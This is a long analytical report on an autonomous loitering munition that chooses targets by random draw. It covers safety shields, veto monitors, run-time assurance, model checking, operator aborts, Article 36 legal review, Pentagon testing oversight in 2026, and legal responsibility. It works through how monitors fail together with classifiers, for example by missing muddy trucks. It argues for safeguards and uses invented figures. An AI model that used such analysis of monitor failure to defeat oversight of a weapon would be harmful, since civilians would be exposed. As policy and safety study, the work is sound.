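Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of harming a civilian. The wind brings the munition in from the north or the south with equal probability, and from either side it can take a shot with a 2% risk or one with no risk. A policy that takes the risky shot only from the north has an overall risk of 1%, which is within the limit, while a policy that takes it from both sides has a risk of 2% and exceeds the limit. When the munition arrives from the north, a shield cannot distinguish between the two policies because it has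 no information about what the munition would have done from the south.

Checking each decision separately does not limit the risk that builds up over many decisions. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates risk from the current situation onward and leaves out risks already taken. Ten independent decisions that each carry a 1% risk together carry a 9.6% risk. For target selection, these results suggest that excluding civilian objects completely is better than giving them a small probability of being selected.

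### A monitor that can veto

The exclusion fails if the classifier labels C as military. A separate monitor can examine the selected target just before the attack and veto it. If the draw still selects C 5.5% of the time and the monitor lets C through in 2% of those cases, the chance of an attack on C falls from 5.5% to about 0.11% (0.055 × 0.02).

This assumes that the monitor's errors are independent of the scores. Suppose instead that the monitor misses only muddy trucks, which are 2% of all trucks, and misses them every time. The average chance of attack is still 0.11%, but for a muddy truck it is 5.5%, and after a week of rain most trucks may be muddy. If mud also raises C's score to 0.81, the munition attacks a muddy truck 32% of the time, and the average rises to about 0.64%.

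A filter is therefore no better than the classification behind it. A monitor that rereads the first classifier's label adds nothing, because a truck with the wrong label will pass both checks. A monitor with a different sensor and different training data should do better, but testers still have to measure how often it and the classifier fail together.

Run-time assurance combines a monitor and a backup while a system is operating. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a common version, Simplex. A learned controller proposes actions, and a monitor checks whether it should keep control. If not, a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over. This backup only has to keep the system safe, so it can perform the task less well than the learned controller.

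*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette et al., 2026) distinguishes switching to a backup from filtering, which changes the proposed command only as much as safety requires. Filtering suits steering, where a slightly gentler turn may be enough. A decision to attack C can't be adjusted by degrees, so a monitor for target selection has to switch to the backup.

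### What happens after a veto

Limits can leave a system with nothing it is allowed to do. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls these situations "stuck" states and notes that they can occur even when perception is perfect. When no action meets its safety threshold, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* permits the actions closest in safety to the safest one available. This rule makes sense for a robot that has to move somewhere, but a munition whose only options were targets would attack the least bad one, so "attack nothing" must always be an option.

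Drawing again after a veto is a poor fallback. With twenty civilian trucks in view, the draw selects a truck 54% of the time. The munition's chance of attacking a truck is about 1.1% if it holds fire after a veto, but about 2.3% if it keeps drawing until the monitor approves a draw, assuming the monitor assesses each draw independently.

A fallback also needs to cover what happens after the munition holds fire. A satellite in safe mode can run on solar power while it waits for instructions, but a loitering munition will run out of power and come down. Planners need to choose a disposal area in advance and make sure the munition keeps enough power to reach it. During a dive, a veto works only while the munition can still pull away. If the monitor has not responded before it is too late to pull away, the software should treat the lack of a response as a veto.

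### Calculating the risk exactly

Testers can estimate how a weapon that makes random choices will behave by running it repeatedly. If the model of the weapon is small enough, they can instead use probabilistic model checking, in which software lists every state the system can reach, with the probability of each step, and calculates the exact probability of a specified event.

Suppose C is out of the draw, and a civilian car may pull up beside the target before the munition arrives. The chance is 1% at A and 4% at B, which is nearer the road. The requirement is that the probability of a car ever being beside the target at impact is at most 2%. In the notation of model checkers, where F means "eventually", this is:

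P≤0.02 [ F *car beside target at impact* ]

In the model, that event can happen in two ways, with probabilities of 0.525 × 0.01 = 0.00525 and 0.475 × 0.04 = 0.019. The total is about 2.4%, so the munition fails. It would pass if it selected A at least two-thirds of the time, or if the software excluded B.

A checker that followed only the munition's most likely choice, A, would report 1% and wrongly pass the munition. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found an extreme case in a game where a climber dodges falling objects. The calculated probability of the climber ever being hit was 0 when they followed only the learned policy's most probable action in each state, but 1 when they included every action the policy might draw. The calculation had no time limit, so even a small chance of a hit at each step could add up to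 certainty.

The full calculation also took about 22 minutes instead of two and a half, because random choices let the policy reach five times as many states. The method requires a policy without memory and a world divided into separate states and actions. It would not apply to a munition that stores records of earlier sightings unless engineers made that memory part of the state, which enlarges the model further.

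Richard and colleagues describe a way to use such proofs in operation. Engineers formally verify a policy for what the system may do before deployment, and the software then only has to compare each proposed action with it. They caution that a mission goal in ordinary language is not specific enough for a checker to prove that the system will meet it. A checker can prove that the system will stay inside a given area, for example, but not that it will avoid needless harm.

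### What a proof leaves to perception

The 1% and 4% in the example came from outside the model, as would any figure for how often the classifier mistakes a truck for armour. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a study of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, shows the usual method. It replaces the camera and neural network with a table of how often the network confused one position with another on a representative set of images. The analysis assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution. If the munition's table came from images of dry roads, the proof would still be mathematically correct, but it would not cover the weapon's behaviour on wet roads.

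Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, replace each error rate with a range calculated from the data. If a classifier made no errors on 299 independent images of trucks, the tester would enter a range of 0 to 1% instead of zero. The shield then permits only actions that are safe enough across the whole range. Its guarantee holds if the true rates lie within the ranges. The guaranteed version was too slow for the largest models they tried, and they offer no such guarantee for a faster version.

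Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check for use in a new environment. They collect data there and calculate the probability that the error rates there fall within the ranges used in the proof. A commander could then learn that a proof made for one valley probably does not apply in the next. However, someone must first collect labelled images in the new valley, which may be impossible behind enemy lines. The researchers tested the method only on a synthetic route-following task and a simulated car on a hill.

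Proofs are also hard to extend to long missions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that the most mature tools check one decision at a time. A policy can pass that check at every step and still fail as small errors accumulate. Most methods also assume that engineers know how the surroundings respond to each action, which is hard to know in combat because the surroundings include an enemy.

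### Evidence from aircraft, cars and a satellite

The F-16 tests in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* are good evidence that a run-time filter can enforce physical limits. The filter repeatedly calculates whether a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would keep the aircraft within its limits. As the aircraft nears a limit, the filter blends more of the backup's commands into the pilot's. Pilots deliberately flew towards an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and an invisible fence, and the aircraft stayed within all three.

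The flights also showed that the filter depended on its model, which treated the aircraft as a point and ignored wind. The load on the aircraft briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model. The filter sometimes intervened well before the aircraft reached the floor.

Hobbs and colleagues tested a neural network controller in orbit on a small satellite. The network had to keep a sensor pointed in a set direction without letting the Sun come within 45 degrees of it. The team first ran thousands of simulations, then ten tests on the flight processor and eight with flight hardware. The processor tests showed that the pointing commands contained an error and that the network was issuing them too often. In orbit, the satellite behaved much as the team had predicted from the ground tests.

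The team also built a "watchdog", a statistical model that uses the network's internal activity to predict how well it will perform. On the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement about 350 seconds later, when it turned away to avoid the Sun. This result is promising, but it comes from one scenario. The tests left out perception, and the team has not yet published results for the guardrails that would intervene.

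Both projects enforced limits on quantities that instruments can measure, such as altitude or the angle to the Sun. Their methods should transfer fairly well to keeping a munition inside an area. They offer little help in keeping it away from civilians, because no instrument measures whether a truck is civilian. The F-16 pilots tried to break the limits, but nobody tried to deceive the sensors.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points to the same gap. It fed a simulated car faulty high-level commands and found that safety checks on the vehicle alone did not keep it on its mission. A munition could likewise obey every limit on speed, height and area and still fly accurately into C.

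### A person who can stop the attack

The last layer is an operator with an abort button. Suppose the munition begins its dive 20 seconds before impact and can pull away up to five seconds before impact. If the video takes two seconds to arrive and the abort command another two, the operator has 11 seconds to look, understand and decide.

Richard and colleagues report that in studies of remote supervision, the time available is consistently one of the best predictors of whether people take over successfully, and often matters more than experience. Scharre compares such a takeover to giving a passenger the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, which creates only "the illusion of control". Earlier warnings help, and *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts safety violations so that test pilots have time to abort the manoeuvre.

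The operator also has to recognise the mistake. If mud makes C look like armour to the camera, it may look like armour on the operator's screen too. The other layers also make the task harder, because if they reduce attacks on C to 0.11%, the operator will see about 900 proper attacks for each one that should be stopped. Richard and colleagues note that people pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable, and that explanations from the system can make them rely on it too much. They recommend recording how often operators reject recommendations, and why. Trainers could also insert known civilian trucks into exercises and count how many the operators catch.

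### The military cost of tight limits

Every limit also stops some attacks that the commander wanted. A five-minute search may end before the target appears, and a monitor will sometimes veto an attack on real armour. Suppose the standard monitor passes 2% of trucks and wrongly vetoes 10% of military vehicles, while a stricter setting passes 0.5% and wrongly vetoes 30%. For every 100 munitions that would otherwise attack armour, the stricter setting stops 20 more attacks than the standard one. In the desert, with one truck in view, it prevents about 0.08 attacks on trucks per 100 munitions, which makes it hard to justify. It is much easier to justify on a busy road with twenty trucks in view, where it prevents about 0.8.

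An enemy can also exploit the limits. If the munition will not attack within 100 metres of a civilian vehicle, the enemy can protect its tanks by parking an old truck beside each one. Relaxing the rule would restore the military advantage but put civilians at risk, because the munition cannot distinguish an abandoned truck from an occupied one.

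## Carrying out the legal review and deciding to field

A legal reviewer has to judge a weapon together with the limits on its use, because a munition that is lawful on the salt flat may be unlawful in a town. The reviewer can approve it, reject it or approve it with conditions, and officials then decide whether to field it. (The munition figures in this section are invented for illustration.)

### What Article 36 requires

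A state bound by Article 36 must review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The reviewer determines whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". If only some uses would be unlawful, the state must restrict the weapon to lawful ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that reviewers assess the normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. On a road where trucks pass every few minutes, meeting a civilian truck is part of normal use, so the reviewer must consider the possibility of an attack on C.

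More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but researchers know of fewer than 20 countries that carry out reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties, yet both carry out reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 binds states outside the treaty. Buchan argues that such states must still check their weapons before fielding them, because the Geneva Conventions oblige every state to "ensure respect" for the law of war. That duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, which applies from the first study of a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state.

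A review at the study stage can be brief, but this is the easiest time to ask whether the munition's random draw will include objects classified as civilian, because nobody has written the code yet. A state that buys the finished munition must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's. If the sales documents give only hit rates, the buyer may not know that the munition chooses at random.

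The draw could also happen in command software that assigns targets to munitions. Buchan counts software that helps people find targets as a "means of warfare", which Article 36 covers. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so an American reviewer might miss a draw in separate command software unless they treat that software as an integral part of the weapon.

### The evidence a reviewer needs

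In 2015, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a seminar on these reviews with participants from six states. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin (2015) drew on the discussions to argue that the main difficulty was technical, because engineers had no reliable way to test weapons with advanced autonomy. Some software was so long that a reviewer could not check it all after development, so a dedicated team had to test it while it was being written. A weapon that relied on satellites or ground radar could also have many combinations of failures.

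Boulanin proposed starting reviews early, bringing in engineers and doctors as well as lawyers, and sharing the cost of testing among allies. But states may be reluctant to reveal technical secrets or to share test results that could expose them to liability.

A random draw is one of the easier things to check, because the reviewer can ask for the selection code and for bench tests that force every possible draw. The reviewer also needs the misclassification rate for each kind of scene, evidence of how often the classifier and the monitor fail together, and a demonstration of what the munition does when it loses its satellite signal.

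The classifier is harder to assess. Buchan warns that a neural network may distinguish soldiers from civilians very well in tests without anyone being able to explain why, so that its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". The network may also have learned from biased data, change its behaviour after approval, or make errors when an enemy uses disguise. Buchan suggests restricting the weapon to defence, to stable surroundings or to use under constant, direct human control if the technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewer on these points. Constant human control would remove the munition's autonomy, so requiring it would amount to rejecting the autonomous mode.

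### Does a random draw make a weapon indiscriminate?

The reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans this type of weapon by name, then applies the general rules. The most important rule here is Article 51(4) of the Protocol, which prohibits attacks using a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". A common example is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which could hit London but could not be aimed at a particular barracks there.

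The closest published discussion of the munition's case is the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer. Trumbull accepts that operators will often not know which object in a set of targets a weapon will attack, but argues that this does not necessarily make using the weapon unlawful. The post does not discuss a random draw, so a reviewer has to work from the treaty.

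On a strict reading of the treaty, the munition fails even on the salt flat, because the treaty requires a *specific* objective and the commander can direct the munition at "A or B" but not at A. This reading has the advantage of taking the words literally, and it would ensure that a person had chosen each target.

But the same paragraph describes prohibited attacks as being of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians "without distinction". A random choice between two military vehicles with no civilians for many kilometres around does not fit that description. The strict reading would also prohibit many weapons that follow a fixed rule, because their commanders cannot choose the individual target either. Boulanin reports that armed forces already have munitions that detect and attack vehicles by their shape, and that using these munitions is considered lawful in certain circumstances,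 usually in uncluttered places where civilians are unlikely to be present.

Alternatively, a reviewer could object only when the draw can select an unlawful target. At a temperature of 0.1, the munition attacks C, the civilian truck, in 5.5% of runs. It favours military vehicles by about 17 to 1 and would be harmless in an empty desert, so it may not be indiscriminate in all circumstances. If so, a reviewer could approve it for deserts only, but that would not justify using it where C is present. The Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. Here the software has already classified the truck as civilian, and a few lines of code would exclude it from the draw.

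This second test is still too weak if it covers only the type of target. B is a military vehicle even when it stands beside the clinic, but an attack on it there might cause excessive civilian harm, and such an attack is also indiscriminate under the Protocol. Even if the harm were not excessive, the attacker would have to choose A if the two targets offered a similar military advantage. A better test is whether every attack the draw could produce would be lawful at that place and time.

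| What the draw can select | The commander must be able to choose the target | Every target must be military | Every possible attack must be lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B on the salt flat | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A or B, with B beside the clinic | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| A, B or C | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The reviewer should keep the third test in proportion. At a temperature of 0.02, the munition selects a correctly classified truck about once in 96,000 runs. If the classifier mistakes one truck in 1,000 for armour, and the munition selects a third of those, misclassification causes about 30 times as many attacks on trucks as the random selection of correctly classified ones. The reviewer should still require the developer to remove civilian objects from the draw, because doing so has almost no drawbacks, but most of the danger to trucks would remain.

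Some people object to any machine choosing at random whom to kill, even between two lawful targets. They could appeal to the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Boulanin lists the clause as the last step of a review. Buchan thinks state practice supports using it only to interpret other rules. If so, the clause could not prohibit the munition by itself.

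### How much error the law accepts

The law of war sets no maximum error rate. Trumbull explains that the law requires reasonable, good-faith judgements based on the information people have or should have, and does not treat every civilian death as a violation. According to Boulanin, whether a weapon that recognises a lawful target 80% of the time is good enough depends on the target, the weapon's effects and where forces use it.

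Trumbull illustrates the point with an imaginary drone that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. Whether that is tolerable depends heavily on the mix of vehicles it encounters. If it encounters 20 buses for every armoured vehicle, about two-thirds of its attacks will be on buses. If it encounters one bus for every 100 armoured vehicles, the share falls to about one in 1,000. A reviewer who sees only the 99% figure cannot know which situation applies.

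Trumbull would let operators reduce the danger by flying the drone at night, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools and fitting a smaller warhead where civilians might be near. These precautions are sensible, but a school bus is still a civilian object when it is empty, and displaced families may sleep in one. The drone's accuracy may also differ in the dark, so testers would have to measure it again. Operators can take these precautions only if the developer has built in the settings, which is why Trumbull addresses the advice to weapons designers.

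Reviewers could also use human performance as a standard. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots need not behave perfectly in war if they can behave better than soldiers. Boulanin similarly suggests asking how far automation improves compliance with the law compared with existing weapons. The comparison is useful because it stops reviewers from demanding perfection of a machine that may be better than what it replaces.

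The comparison with soldiers is hard to turn into a pass mark, though. Testers would need to know how often soldiers misidentify trucks in the same scenes, and a rested crew on a test range may do much better than an exhausted one under fire. Equal average error rates can also conceal different risks. Soldiers who misidentify 1% of trucks may make scattered mistakes, while software with the same rate may attack every truck of one model. Even if the munition matches a soldier, the legal duty to take feasible precautions is a strong reason to make a cheap change that would halve its errors.

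### From evidence to a decision

An assurance case sets out what the evidence has to prove, because test reports alone do not show that a weapon is acceptable. The main claim for the munition might be that it is acceptable for daytime attacks on armoured vehicles in open country, with up to 20 civilian vehicles in view. Several narrower claims would support this main claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
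|---|---|---|
| The draw never includes an object classified as civilian | Selection code, and bench tests that force every draw | A software update |
| The classifier mistakes no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for armour | Trials for each vehicle type and kind of weather | Unfamiliar vehicles or enemy disguises |
| The munition does not attack within 100 metres of a listed protected site | Tests at and around the boundary | An unlisted clinic or a false satellite signal |
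| Commanders understand that they cannot choose between A and B | Training records and exercises | A new unit that has not had the training |

The reviewer can use the last column to write conditions of use. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist for keeping the vehicle within the conditions where it works. For the munition, the checklist could require an up-to-date list of protected sites. It could also limit launches to cases where commanders would accept an attack on any military vehicle in the area, since they cannot know which one the munition will select.

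The assurance case also suggests when to review the weapon again. Buchan thinks a new review is necessary after a material change to the weapon or to the state's legal obligations, but that Article 36 does not require continuous review. A drone made lighter to save fuel does not need a new review, while defensive software that its owners modify to attack enemy networks does. Raising the munition's temperature from 0.02 to 0.1 should also count as a material change. It changes only one number in a file, but if C can still enter the draw, it makes the munition thousands of times more likely to select the truck.

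Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review for a variant of an approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute, Kwik (2025) points out that triggers based on such changes can miss flaws discovered after approval. In one of Kwik's hypothetical cases, drones mistake civilians for targets when their cameras see a local clothing pattern from a particular angle. The tests did not reveal this flaw, and neither the drones nor the region has changed since approval.

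Kwik therefore proposes treating every legal approval as provisional. Forces would actively collect reports from the field, and reviewers could quickly restrict or withdraw an approval. Units would also share reports of errors with each other, because one platoon may dismiss a single mistake as an accident. Suppose a review accepted that no more than one in 1,000 of the munition's attacks would hit a civilian vehicle. Two platoons then make 20 attacks each, and each hits one civilian vehicle. At the accepted rate, a platoon would have about a one in 50 chance of hitting at least one, but the chance of two or more hits in all 40 attacks would be only about one in 1,300. The two hits are therefore strong evidence that the rate is wrong or that conditions have changed.

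The main objection to the scheme is that the first mistakes still harm civilians. Kwik accepts that some mistakes will be unavoidable but argues that forces can avoid repeating them. The scheme is also expensive, current law probably doesn't require it, and a new review could take longer than the month in which the drones kill civilians in the example. Kwik therefore wants commanders to act before the reviewers do, by grounding the drones, checking the area for civilians first or using the drones only in defence. This all depends on forces finding out whom they have hit. Kwik cites research showing that American assessments after attacks are often incomplete and tend to focus more on mission success than on civilian harm.

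An expiry date on the approval would provide some protection when nobody notices an event that should trigger a new review. The approval might lapse after a year or 200 attacks, whichever came first. Article 36 does not mention expiry dates, and withdrawing a useful weapon during a war could lead to soldiers' deaths. Reviewers could reduce that risk by starting the renewal early and limiting it to the field reports, the list of software changes and a repeat of selected tests.

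### Approval in the United States and Europe

In the United States, lawyers in the service that wants the weapon review it before formal development and again before the first production contract, according to Boulanin's 2015 account. They can approve it, reject it or attach conditions.

Most lethal autonomous weapons also need the two senior approvals in Directive 3000.09. Before development, officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgement and keeps attacks within a set time and area. They also look for safeguards against failure, a credible test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that tests have confirmed the design and that training, procedures and a completed legal review are in place. Some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as guns that protect a ship from missiles, are exempt from the senior review. In urgent cases, the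 deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review. These rules come from the directive's 2023 version, which the government was due to replace in September 2026.

None of these steps includes a specific check for whether a weapon chooses at random. The question should come up when officials examine human judgement or reliability, but only if the developer has disclosed the random draw or the testers have found it.

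In Britain, military lawyers from the army, navy and air force conduct the reviews at a Ministry of Defence centre. The experts they consult confirm that the written advice is factually accurate, and another lawyer checks the advice. Sweden's review body, which has existed since 1974, is independent of the government but can only give advice. In Switzerland, the state cannot complete the purchase of a weapon until reviewers confirm that it complies with international law. These descriptions date from 2015, and the procedures may have changed.

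### Testing capacity and the push for speed in 2026

The approval steps depend on good evidence. The Pentagon's independent source of that evidence is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved against the office in May 2025. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who linked the decision partly to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a missile defence programme.

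By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track for new weapons, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) takes these figures from a June report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors warned that staff cuts were letting weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The figures cover all kinds of weapon, so they do not show how many autonomous ones went without independent oversight.

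The office has also removed all its public reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation in August. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money. Classified reports may still reach reviewers and approving officials, but outsiders have lost a way to check whether the testing was adequate.

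Meanwhile, the department is reorganising to buy drones faster. In the summer, Hegseth created a post to manage unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026) describes in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* as the military's twelfth combatant command. A November memo is meant to speed up the lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

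The new command is due to begin limited operations by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its planners must consult Congress on buying powers by December 31, 2026, and choose a commander by January 7. If Congress does not pass the necessary law, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the planners' memo. Vincent reports no milestones for testing or legal review. Letting one command both buy and use drones could get error reports to developers sooner, as Kwik recommends. It could also put the people who judge a weapon under the same commander as those who want it fielded.

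There is a serious case for fielding weapons quickly. An enemy can change its drones and decoys faster than a long approval process lets the military respond, and troops without defences die while they wait for a better-tested weapon. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that the Pentagon was right to remove many old barriers, and note that a new board can waive testing rules that no statute requires. They object that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. President Trump's June memorandum called for reliable, controllable AI, but they write that it named no office to ensure this and directed no money to the work. They write mostly about generative AI, which the department wants to adopt within 30 days of a model's release, but their warning that troops will bypass systems they do not trust also applies to weapons.

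How much delay is worthwhile depends on the weapon. A gun that shoots down drones over an empty stretch of sea can do little harm to civilians, and people may die while it is delayed. The case for waiting is much stronger for the munition on a busy road. Even there, a tester with the selection code can probably find out within days whether the draw can reach C, so a tight deadline is a poor reason to skip that check. Measuring how often the classifier mistakes trucks for armour takes far longer, and managers in a hurry will be tempted to cut those trials first.

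## Assigning responsibility for a chance outcome

Suppose officials field the munition with a temperature of 0.1 and no rule that excludes civilian objects. It finds A, B and C on a road, attacks C, the civilian truck, and kills the driver. Its settings allowed that choice 5.5% of the time. (The munition figures in this section are invented for illustration.)

The commander can truthfully say that this attack was unlikely, but the chance of at least one attack on C over 20 such engagements is 1 − 0.945²⁰, or 68%. The chance passes 50% at the 13th engagement. Anyone who knew the odds could foresee that one of the 20 launches would probably kill a truck driver, though not which one. At a temperature of 0.02, the chance over 20 engagements is only about one in 4,800, so an attack on C would surprise even someone who knew the odds.

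Responsibility for the driver's death depends largely on what people knew about the 5.5% risk. They may have measured it and accepted it, failed to measure it when they could have, or had no way of knowing it. The last case is rare for a draw written in code, because anyone who can read the code and the scores can calculate the odds. It is more plausible if an unprecedented sensor fault raises C's score to 0.80 and its chance of selection to 30%.

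### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Bo (2022) explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that to convict someone of an unlawful attack, prosecutors must show some form of intent or knowledge, called the mental element of the crime. People act with direct intent if they want the result, and with indirect intent if they are practically certain of it. They are reckless if they foresee a risk and take it without justification. They are negligent if they fail to foresee what a careful person would have foreseen.

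The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires "intent and knowledge" unless it provides otherwise. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, traces how the court has interpreted those words. In 2007, judges in the Lubanga case thought it enough that a suspect knew of a risk and accepted it. In 2009, judges in the Bemba case rejected that reading and required "virtual certainty", which is now the court's leading view. A commander who knows of a 5.5% risk, or even a 68% risk, does not meet that standard.

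Over 100 engagements, however, the chance of at least one attack on C is 99.7%. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who orders all 100 is virtually certain that the munition will attack a civilian truck. The defence could reply that any air force in a long war is virtually certain that some of its bombs will hit civilians, and that this knowledge alone does not make its commanders criminals. But those bombs go astray, whereas this munition can attack C even after its software has classified it as civilian. It is unclear whether a court would combine the engagements in this way.

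Additional Protocol I uses a different word, "wilfully". According to SIPRI (2022), the ICRC interprets this to include recklessness in its commentary on the Protocol, and international tribunals have agreed, though some lawyers still dispute it. On that reading, a commander who knew the odds and launched the munition where civilian trucks were common might be guilty of a war crime under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute. National laws also differ.

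Low odds are a much weaker defence for someone who wants C destroyed. Greipl reports that most scholars think a person who means to cause a result has the necessary intent even if success is very unlikely, while a minority would also require awareness that the result will follow. On the majority view, a commander who launches the munition hoping that the draw selects C acts with intent, while one who regrets the same 5.5% chance does not. A guilty commander could therefore use the draw to conceal this intent, and investigators would have to look for other evidence, such as messages or repeated launches at times when trucks filled the road.

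### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" of the crimes, a much lower standard than virtual certainty. A test report giving the 5.5% figure might seem to meet that standard easily.

Command responsibility is difficult to apply because it requires that a subordinate committed a crime. Heller notes that nearly all scholars refuse to count a machine as a subordinate. If the soldier who launched the munition lacked the mental element, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The doctrine would apply if, for example, an operator raised the temperature to kill truck drivers and the commander ignored the warning signs. Prosecutors would not need to name the operator in that case. Heller cites a ruling by the Yugoslavia tribunal that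 it is enough to show that the culprits belonged to a unit under the commander's control.

Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, adds that "should have known" requires more than the ordinary foreseeability of negligence law. The officer must have had information warning of this type of violation. For a weapon that learns, this may mean knowing both how the model works and what the individual unit has learned in earlier battles. A one-line warning in the manual would be enough if the weapon chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

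### State responsibility

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and that breaches its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, and establishing state responsibility does not require first finding an individual guilty. Scholars have explored state responsibility less than the supposed gap in individual responsibility, according to *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*. Pacholska (2022) also approaches the debate from the perspective of state responsibility in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*.

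The main question is whether the attack breached the law. SIPRI reports that the United States does not regard unintended harm from an equipment malfunction as a violation in itself. Switzerland argues that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and harm caused by their autonomous weapons, even when a malfunction is the cause. The dispute matters less here because the munition selected an option that its settings allowed, which is not a malfunction.

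SIPRI also asks whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time is indiscriminate, and concludes that nobody can answer this in the abstract. The munition's 5.5% is harder to defend, because the law requires feasible precautions and it would have been easy to keep C out of the draw. Failing to take precautions is not by itself a war crime, but it can put the state in breach of the law. A known probability is therefore more useful in a claim against the state than in a prosecution at the ICC.

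### What each person would answer for

The table combines these legal rules with ordinary professional duties. Most of its entries concern blame or discipline, not crime.

| | Risk measured and accepted | Risk measurable but not measured | Risk nobody could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Left C in the draw | Did not calculate or disclose the odds | Must correct the fault |
| Tester | Did the job, if the report was clear | Omitted a basic check | Must add the new condition to the tests |
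| Legal reviewer | Approved a draw that included civilian objects | Did not ask what the draw could select | Must review the weapon again |
| Approving official | Accepted the risk for the whole force | Accepted an incomplete file | Must restrict or suspend the weapon |
| Commander | Launched near trucks, knowing the odds | Little to answer for if the manual gave no warning | Answers only for later launches |
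| State | Probably in breach | Probably in breach | Disputed |

When people measured the risk and accepted it, the approving official and the commander bear the most responsibility, the official for accepting the odds for every future launch and the commander for accepting them on a road with trucks on it. The designer is also to blame for leaving C in the draw, but is hard to prosecute. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is liable only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it and someone else commits it. SIPRI adds that prosecutors may struggle to link the designer's work to the conflict if the designer wrote the software before the war began.

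If nobody measured the risk, the failure is usually negligence, which is not a war crime under either treaty, although some states criminalise negligent violations and others can impose discipline. SIPRI notes that users may generally assume that the people before them did their jobs properly, so a commander whose manual did not mention the risk can reasonably blame the tester. The commander loses that excuse by ignoring the manual or refusing to install an available update that removed civilian objects from the draw. A tester who suspected that C was in the draw and avoided checking would be closer to reckless than negligent.

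It can be hard to tell whether a risk was unknowable or merely unmeasured. In Scherer's invented example, a learning weapon has fought in the Caucasus, where snipers often used a particular kind of house. In Sana'a, it mistakes a similar house for a sniper's nest and kills ten civilians. Its commanders had used such weapons before without incident and might not have foreseen the mistake. But soldiers who had fought in the area knew that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor position for a sniper, and someone could have asked them.

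If nobody had measured how likely the weapon was to attack C, the first such attack should prompt an immediate check of the code. After an unforeseeable fault, whoever launches the weapon again is no longer blameless unless someone has found the cause or restricted the weapon.

### The responsibility gap

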